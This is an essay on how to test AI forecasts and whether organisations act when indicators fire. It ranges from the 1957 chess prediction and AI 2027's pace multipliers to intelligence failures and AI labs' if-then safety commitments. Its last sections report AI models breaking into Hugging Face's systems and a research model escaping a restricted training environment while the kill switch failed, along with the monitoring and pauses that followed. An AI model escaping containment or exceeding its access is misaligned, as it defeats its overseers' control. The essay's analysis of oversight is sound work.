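Anyone can check a claim that comes with a threshold and a year, but the result may be poor evidence about the thesis behind it. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made some of the field's earliest dated claims in a 1957 lecture. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces their four predictions for the next ten years. They expected a computer to be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Their broader thesis was that machines could already think, learn and create,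 and would in "a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

### The chess champion

The chess prediction was due in 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Both the missed deadline and the eventual success were indisputable, which is not true of most AI forecasts.

Early researchers had expected success at chess to mean much more than it did. In a review of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field, according to which young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that mastering great chess would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". Simon had helped design a program that imitated how a grandmaster thinks, by looking at a few promising moves and ignoring the rest. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a 1996 Spokesman-Review story published just after Kasparov beat an earlier version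 of Deep Blue, reports that Simon admitted he had not foreseen the part brute force would play.

This mistake was in estimating a likelihood. Suppose a researcher in 1957 thought that a computer chess champion was 90% likely by 1997 if somebody discovered the general principles of intelligence, and 5% likely if nobody did. Deep Blue's victory would then favour the discovery by 18 to 1. A researcher who knew that fast search could win without those principles might have raised the 5% to 80%. The same victory, though a clear result, would then be weak evidence for the discovery, favouring it by only about 1.1 to 1.

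It is easy to dismiss a test after losing. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once described chess as a creative endeavour, said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that a year earlier he had told students computers would need many years to challenge the best players, and he remarked on how many people were rushing to declare Deep Blue's victory irrelevant to AI.

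The way the programs developed supports the revision better. In *AI as Sport* (1997), the AI pioneer John McCarthy recalls that in about 1969 chess programmers stopped making their programs select promising moves, because examining every move worked better. McCarthy compared the result to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing, which would produce some science but mainly very fast flies. He published this after the match, but the change of method was nearly thirty years old by then, so a careful planner could have rewritten the chess entry in 1970.

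Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, disputed the brute-force account and credited Deep Blue's improvement between its two matches with Kasparov to added chess knowledge. They noted that its speed had only doubled. Because the program had to consider four or five continuations at each turn, doubling its speed let it look at most half a turn further ahead. Added knowledge may explain why the 1997 machine was stronger than the 1996 one, but both depended on far more calculation than any human player could do.

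Simon never gave up on the predictions. In a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. The prediction about a theorem has also come true, but 59 years too late for anyone who had made plans for 1967. An Anthropic model found the argument that settled the invariant subspace problem in December 2026.

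### Canaries

In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed four warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. He called them canaries, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of bad air. Etzioni had learned from chess, so he excluded games in advance, arguing that most of the intelligence in a game-playing system comes from the people who frame the problem for it. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical commentary, reprints his article in full.

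| Canary | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Unclear. Research agents plan their own experiments, but people still give them the question |
| AI drives as well as a person | Depends on the reading. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, which is not the same as driving anywhere |
| An AI doctor matches human doctors across a wide range of tasks | Unclear. Etzioni listed tasks such as interviewing patients and consulting other doctors, but set no pass mark |
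| An assistant such as Alexa can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met by ordinary chatbots |

Etzioni told Alexa that a trophy didn't fit into a carry-on bag "because it is too large" and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer, and Etzioni concluded that such a system was hardly about to take over the world. Chatbots now handle questions like this easily. He wrote that worrying about evil AI was premature "until the canaries start dying", so by his own wording the reassurance held only until the first one died. He didn't say what it would mean if only one died.

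The commentary's main objection is that even a highly diagnostic indicator could come too late to be useful. Etzioni promised "ample time" to prepare once a canary collapsed, but an AI doctor would need such a range of skills that human-level AI might be very close by then. The critic compares this to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, looked for earlier signs. In their method, experts list the milestones leading to a major event and draw arrows from each one to the milestones that depend on it. The canaries are the milestones that make many others possible, or that lie on the only route to an important one. They tried this on AI that could match an average adult at the skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves.

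They found three candidates. The first was variable binding, which means representing things abstractly enough to swap their roles, as in telling "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". The second was flexible memory, which means storing, reusing and revising knowledge. The third was reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

On Cremer and Whittlestone's map, variable binding leads to grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now write fluent prose and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so either they acquired variable binding along the way or some of the arrows on the map were wrong. Nobody can say which, because Cremer and Whittlestone gave no test for variable binding. An early warning sign is useful only if people can detect it before the event it is meant to predict. Flexible memory would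 be easier to test, for instance by checking whether a system does a job better after a month of practice, but they gave no threshold or date for it either. They offered the map as an illustration, and said that only tracking such predictions would show whether the method works.

### Newman's two paths

In January 2025, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote a list of indicators with a deadline. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On Newman's slow path, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone by 2035, but the world is not drastically different. On the fast path, AI speeds up its own development and AGI could arrive in about four years. If the fast path was right, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on "more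 or less all of them in 2026".

Spending on data centres is the easiest of his indicators to score. The largest builders spent about $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, and by April planned to spend over $700 billion in 2026, according to AI Prophecy Index, a site that tracks AI forecasts. AI agents have also spread quickly among programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

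| Newman's indicator | Record to December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and extends to tasks without clear answers | AI solved famous mathematical problems, but experts rejected agents' papers on open-ended AI research | Half met |
| AI does work that needs context from across a company | Agents ran experiments for days, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff | Partly met |
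| Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | Narayanan found reliability up only five or ten points in about two years | Not met for reliability |
| Widespread adoption of agents | Rapid growth in software | Met in software |
| People hand over longer and longer tasks | Coding agents now take on large pieces of work | Probably met in software |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | 24.6% of American firms used AI in October, but executives in an earlier survey averaged 1.5 hours a week | Too vague |
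| A larger model that advances on many fronts, preferably by the end of 2025 | Companies rarely disclose the size of their models | Too vague |
| Data-centre spending grows geometrically | Up 84% in 2025, and about 70% planned for 2026 | Met |
| One breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models | No agreed list of breakthroughs exists | Too vague |

This falls well short of "more or less all", so by Newman's rule the fast path looks less likely than it did. He also said that slow and unreliable progress on several indicators would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, but only reliability clearly fits that description. Most of the results fall between the two rules, and he had not said what to conclude in that case.

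The most impressive achievements of 2026 also fit both of his scenarios. In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving, but only on neatly defined problems with right and wrong answers. The fast scenario includes an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and coding but limited at other things, including setting research agendas. A reader checking the list this month would find that both scenarios describe the current situation, though they differ over how long it lasts.

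### How fast the world is moving compared with AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each one a pace multiplier instead of a pass or a fail. A multiplier of 1 means that the world is moving at the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means half that pace. If the scenario reaches some level after six months and the world takes nine, the multiplier is 6/9, or 0.67.

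Their overall answer in February was about 65%. The results varied widely between measures:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a company reaching that figure in June.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, they expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, or about a fifth of the expected gain.

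The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of capability.

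That choice is reasonable, but it changes the forecast a lot. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, so it starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing each number by the multiplier gives the adjusted start and end, in months after publication.

| Multiplier | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
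| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo then pushed their dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

A graphing error caused a different problem. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that the time horizon for coding at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind AI 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrect curve they had originally shared. Readers in 2025 could only have planned around that curve, so an entry should specify which version counts if somebody later finds a mistake.

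The lowest score was for the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, which the authors call uplift. Newman argued in May on his site, Second Thoughts, that this was the most important part of the forecast and that it had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. Changing the starting point can greatly change the score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.25 to 1.50 over a period, but it actually rose from 1.10 to 1.30. The actual gain of 0.20 is 80% of the expected 0.25. Measured from the scenario's 1.25, however, the gain is only 0.05, or 20% of the expected gain.

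The low score means that Lifland and Kokotajlo overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers in April 2025, when they could have asked some of those researchers. Uplift isn't necessarily growing at a sixth of the predicted rate. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so even the revised figures are educated guesses.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimated pace had risen to 70–90% by August. Some of the rise may come from a change in the set of predictions. They removed those whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst results. Removing them makes sense for estimating current speed, but it is a bad way to keep a track record. Also publishing the August figure for the old set would have shown how much of the rise was real.

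### The markers for the end of 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what AI 2027 implied for the end of this year.

| Marker | Scenario at the end of 2026 | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Ahead of the scenario in May |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1 trillion in spring, roughly on schedule |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | About three working weeks | Rapid growth in early 2026 |
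| Speed-up of AI software research | 1.9 times | Estimates of about 2 times for coding alone in August |

The revenue marker looks likely to be met. Anthropic was taking in at least $2.3 billion a month in April, or about $28 billion a year. In August, Lifland and colleagues assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five to sevenfold a year. At the lower rate, Anthropic's annualized revenue would double in a little over five months and pass $55 billion in September.

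The valuation marker is harder to settle. Lifland later said that AI 2027 seemed to show $3 trillion for December, not $2.5 trillion. He relied on secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies, and these valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion. A reader preferred official funding rounds, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Either way, the leading company's value would have to at least double between spring and the end of the year.

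The time-horizon marker depends on the forecasting model. The original model implies about three working weeks, while a newer one, also set to AI 2027's speed, implies about a year. How success is judged matters just as much. A reader of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, cited METR's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about eight when the software's maintainers judge the results instead of an automated test.

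The speed-up marker is probably behind schedule. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimate was that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast. But research also requires experiments, which are limited by computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo had said in February that doubling the speed of coding would speed up research as a whole by much less. They also doubted that the four markers together would make anyone highly confident, by the end of 2026, about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

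### Does the multiplier turn every miss into a delay?

A pace multiplier converts what would be a failure on a pass-or-fail test into a later predicted date, so even a permanent halt in AI progress would look like an ever-longer delay. Suppose the world keeps up with AI 2027 for ten months and then progress stops for good. After 20 months the multiplier is 10/20, or 0.5, and the takeoff that the scenario placed in month 21 moves to month 42. After 40 months the multiplier is 0.25 and the takeoff moves to month 84. However long the halt lasts, the predicted date stays 2.1 times as far from the start as the present.

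In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey similarly complains that forecasters who use METR's time horizons commit to a growth rate, but not to any observation that would make them abandon the trend instead of adjusting the rate. Runchey suggests instead a model that the physicist Didier Sornette uses for financial bubbles. It predicts a window of dates for a sudden change, and fails if the window passes without one. Runchey has not fitted it to the AI data, which are still too sparse for its seven parameters, so it illustrates how to commit to a forecast but does not yet provide a rival one.

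Before calculating any multiplier, Lifland and Kokotajlo check whether events are "roughly on track, or are veering off in a different direction entirely". They adjust the speed only if events are on track. They have also revised their forecasts in both directions in response to results. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows their expected dates for superhuman coding moving later during 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026.

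Lifland and colleagues have not defined "veering off", and two August results show why this is a weakness. In AI 2027, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. They called this prediction "more of a miss", but also wrote that it "has not yet happened", as if it were only delayed. They had also predicted that the public would pay more attention to AI, but the survey they had chosen showed no increase. In the comments, one of them suggested that they perhaps should have left this measure out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a good argument, but it would have been more convincing before the result. A reader proposed grading the measure separately, which would keep the miss on the record without changing the estimated speed.

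The multipliers can be used to test whether the world is following AI 2027, only more slowly. If it is, most measures should lag by a similar factor. In February, revenue was ahead of the scenario, while uplift had scored 17%. Even allowing for the revised starting point, that looks more like a world in which AI sells very well but helps AI research only modestly than a slow version of the scenario. Before their next grading, the authors could set a limit on the spread between multipliers and agree to report the scenario as off course if the results exceed it.

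Even if progress matched AI 2027's predicted pace exactly, the scenario's most important claim would remain untested. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that AI 2027 describes fairly normal progress until early 2027 and an enormous jump afterwards. Someone who expects research bottlenecks to prevent the jump could still accept nearly all of the first part.

### Bets, surveys and yearly scorecards

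The AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed in December 2024 on a pass-or-fail test with ten tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. If AI can do eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident for the bet to be worthwhile (20,000/22,000). Marcus's confidence can't be inferred from the odds in the same way, according to an update to the bet.

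Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two require an expert, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of human ability:

- writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

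Eight passes therefore require at least two from this last group.

The bet deals with several problems that spoil other tests. Like Narayanan's test of a personal assistant, it depends on somebody's judgment, but a panel that both men accept will decide. Each task has a budget of roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so AI can't fail just because nobody found the task worth attempting. The two men have already clarified two tasks, and the one on proofs now requires success on each of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

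Both men agree that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A failure would show much less, since an AI that passed only seven because its screenplays were mediocre could still transform the economy. This year's mathematical results are relevant to the proof task but don't settle it, because proving new theorems is different from translating other people's proofs.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expecting very capable AI soon.

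| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
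| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and badly on AI's effects outside the laboratory. An outdated starting figure for revenue explains only part of that miss, since tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. One question, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, had no result because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

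People who expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This null result is the most useful finding for anyone hoping to test a thesis about AGI. Some people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise fast, but don't believe that high scores bring AGI much closer.

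State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest of these records. It reports grading 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The report never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for every grade. But its authors grade their own predictions, and judgment matters most for partial hits, which made up five of the latest ten results, compared with eight of the previous 59.

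A hit rate of 48% is hard to judge because the predictions have no probabilities attached and many were deliberately about unlikely events. The pattern of misses is more informative. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, counting partial hits as half, gave the report 75% on what the industry would do and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many misses were early rather than wrong. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. An investor who trusts the report on where AI is heading should therefore be wary of its dates.

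### Which results could separate rival theses

The tests differ most in whether people who rejected the thesis would have predicted the same result.

| Test | Thesis behind it | Result | Would its opponents have expected this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Mastering chess requires the principles of general intelligence | Thirty years late | Yes, once fast search worked |
| Etzioni's conversation canary | Human-level AI is not yet near | Canary dead | Yes, those who expected rapid progress |
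| Newman's list | AGI could arrive by about 2028 | Mixed | Yes for mathematics and coding |
| AI 2027's pace | AI will soon automate AI research | 65%, later 70–90% | Largely, up to 2027 |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | General intelligence will exist by the end of 2027 | Open | A failure yes, a success no |
| 2025 survey | Very capable AI will arrive by 2030 | Benchmarks mostly close | Yes, with equal accuracy |
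| State of AI Report | No single thesis | 33 hits in 69 | Not applicable |

Uplift would separate the theses much better than most of these measures. In Newman's slow scenario, AI makes the people looking for research breakthroughs only about twice as productive. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up in coding at 2 times and expected the part above 1 to double every five months, which would make coding about 11 times as fast by the end of 2027 (1 + 2^(16.5/5)). The speed-up would reach 20 times in about May 2028, and he estimates that at that level a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. A speed-up still below 3 times at a leading company at the end of 2027 would count heavily against his forecast, while one above 8 times would be very hard to reconcile with the slow scenario.

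The two sides would first have to agree on a measurement. Lifland and colleagues cite an Anthropic staff survey from April that gave an average of 4 times, and a METR study that found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its figure is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. A company could avoid that problem by having a random share of its ordinary coding tasks done without AI and publishing the difference, though it would have to accept slower work on those tasks.

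## Do people act when an indicator fires?

Suppose a leading AI company finds at the end of 2027 that AI makes its coding nine times as fast, which would be hard to reconcile with Newman's slow scenario. A planner who had written down an eightfold speedup as the threshold for acting could still fail to act. The company may keep the figure private, so the planner doesn't see it. The planner may see it but explain it away, perhaps by saying that staff overrate their tools. Or the planner may accept the figure and then change the promised response.

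### Egypt's missing bombers

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a view known as "the Concept". It held that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields, or missiles that could deter Israeli raids on Egyptian cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Uri Bar-Joseph's history *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) shows that the Concept came from excellent sources close to the Egyptian leadership and accurately described what Egypt's leaders thought at the time.

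In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed Egypt's plan and told his generals to prepare a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land, and because anti-aircraft missiles would protect the troops, Egypt had less need to destroy Israel's air force on the ground. Israel received reports of the change, but its analysts kept watching for the bombers Egypt would have needed for such a strike.

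Egypt received some of the weapons in 1973, when Libya passed on French-built Mirage fighters and the Soviet Union supplied Scud missiles. An analyst could still say the condition was unmet, because nobody had settled how many aircraft or missiles would satisfy it. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, later criticised military intelligence for failing to re-examine the Concept as Egypt's arsenal grew.

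In early October 1973 Egyptian forces massed along the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts took this for an annual exercise. The Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. On 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, Israeli military intelligence listed many of these signs in a paper and still concluded that an Egyptian attack was unlikely.

The analysts saw the signals but used the Concept to explain them away. It held that Egypt could not attack without bombers, so they concluded that a mobilisation without bombers was not preparation for an attack. Suppose an analyst had given an attack a 5% chance and thought the build-up and the evacuation of Soviet families were together 20 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise. The odds of an attack would have risen from 0.05/0.95 to about 1.05, a probability of 51%. For an analyst who was certain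 of the Concept, the probability would have stayed at zero regardless of the evidence.

An earlier correct forecast made the problem worse. In the spring of 1973 Israel had raised its readiness after similar warnings, although the head of military intelligence said war was unlikely. No war came, which gave the analysts more reason to trust their judgment and the government more reason to resent the cost of another alert.

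The Concept included a test of Egypt's weapons, but the assumption that failed was about Egypt's intentions. A plan that assumes Chinese AI developers cannot catch up until they obtain a certain class of chip has the same weakness. Anyone relying on such a plan should also watch for signs that the developers have found a way to catch up without those chips.

### Lit windows in London

Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake with Operation RYAN, which began in 1981. Moscow told its officers to look for signs of preparations for a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government buildings, extra cars outside ministries and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, copied the instructions and later published many of them with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991).

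Gordievsky recalled that many officers did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more.

A list like this can keep raising belief in an attack even when every report on it is accurate. Suppose the lights in a ministry burn late on 90% of nights before an attack and on 50% of ordinary nights. Seeing them on multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.8, and seeing them off multiplies the odds by 0.2. Over ten ordinary nights, an officer should see them on about five times and off about five times. If the officer reports only the nights when they are on, and Moscow treats the nights as independent and the unreported ones as uninformative, the odds rise 19-fold. If Moscow began by putting the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, it would now put it at nearly 2%. Had the officer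 also reported the nights when the lights were off, the estimate would have fallen to about one in 165,000.

RYAN's officers needed indicators that would lower the alarm, such as ministers leaving on holiday or military units sending soldiers home on leave. One source did supply such evidence during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing to attack. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack that month, so the damage RYAN did is uncertain.

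### Planning for an assumption to fail

Both intelligence services let one assumption govern how they read everything else. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for the US Army that starts by finding such assumptions. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes five steps:

1. List the assumptions in a plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, so that the plan would have to change greatly if they failed, and vulnerable, so that they could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime.
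3. Give each of these a signpost, an event or threshold that would show it becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

A foundation might plan to spend ten years retraining shop workers because it expects retailers to adopt AI slowly. That assumption is load-bearing because courses that finish in 2036 would come too late if adoption were fast. Its signpost could be 30% of retailers using AI by the end of 2027, roughly the pace that would lead to 40% a year later. The foundation could shape events by persuading large retailers to give staff early notice of automation. As a hedge, it could design a one-year course now and keep a third of its money uncommitted.

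The foundation starts the hedge before the signpost appears, so the hedge does not depend on anyone noticing the signpost or keeping a promise. It also makes the promised response cheaper. A planner who already has a one-year course prepared faces an easier decision than Israel's leaders, who had to choose between an expensive mobilisation and doing very little.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have attached responses to a different kind of indicator, dangerous abilities in their own models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a developer promising that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Karnofsky's later paper on which capabilities should serve as tripwires (2024) adds a promise to delay deployment if the protections are not ready. The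 aim is to prepare for severe risks without slowing AI development before those risks arrive.

Anthropic adopted such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic's policy grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make biological or chemical weapons, and to make the model harder to steal.

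Anthropic acted on an ambiguous signal, as it had promised, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

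Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it is, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

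A rule to act whenever a danger can't be ruled out works well inside one company, because the company then adds protections even when it is unsure. The rule is much less useful for convincing anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen.

### What triggered OpenAI's pauses

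OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on the site AI Lab Watch, pointed out that this left the real response to be decided later. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

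The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI missed the break-in for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It had been monitoring the activities it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, was rated High, not Critical. Another model, Astra, was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. Several pauses followed that summer and autumn.

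| Event in 2026 | What the 2025 framework promised | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July: models break into Hugging Face | A review of safeguards that seem not to be working | Paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared them one by one |
| 7 August: Astra may be Critical | A halt to development until OpenAI specifies Critical-level safeguards | Paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls |
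| August: both of these, plus rapid internal progress | Nothing further | Paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September: a research model escapes a restricted training environment | A review of safeguards | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |

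Only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed a trigger that OpenAI had named in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results as reasons for the two-week pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led to it. The September pause followed an incident in which a model escaped containment and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

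OpenAI therefore did more than it had promised in response to the two incidents, and arguably less than it had promised in response to the Astra finding. Read plainly, "halt further development" required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra, but it stopped only the part that fell short. OpenAI can defend this by pointing to the rest of the sentence, which requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. But OpenAI wrote those safeguards itself, in the weeks when it needed them. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, which it had expected to update before reaching this point.

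On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, and less than four weeks after the first warning, the company released it with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains. If the protections are good, this is how an if-then commitment should work, since its purpose is to allow development to continue safely. Outsiders can't use the 2025 document to check whether they are good, because it sets no standard for protections at the Critical level.

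OpenAI had partly foreseen the incidents. Its framework warned that a model able to get around the company's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. But the framework's conditions for halting depended on what a model could do in tests, and none covered a model actually getting out.

OpenAI has since filled some of that gap. Under its August monitoring rules, the system pages staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies an observation, a deadline and a response. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, so there will be pressure to trim it if nothing happens for a year.

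### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic changed its promised response before reaching the thresholds where that response would have been most burdensome. Its original policy required a temporary pause in training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not weaken any existing protection, but turned some demanding future ones into industry-wide recommendations.

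Anthropic presents this as a response to what it had learned. It had found that thresholds were much harder to measure than it expected, that governments were moving slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND researchers had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that defining its higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have been worse. Instead it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its progress on them openly, and report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

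Critics see version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's argument that unilateral commitments make little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic had never made the policy conditional on other companies adopting one. Employees had said the policy might change as they learned what worked, which is a much weaker warning than saying it depended on other companies.

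Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. The company writes that it recognised from the start that it would probably find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would help by then. It later learned that this hope had failed. The 2023 policy could have stated that assumption, set a date for checking it, and said what would happen to the pause if governments had not acted. People who relied on the pause would then have known that it depended on government help.

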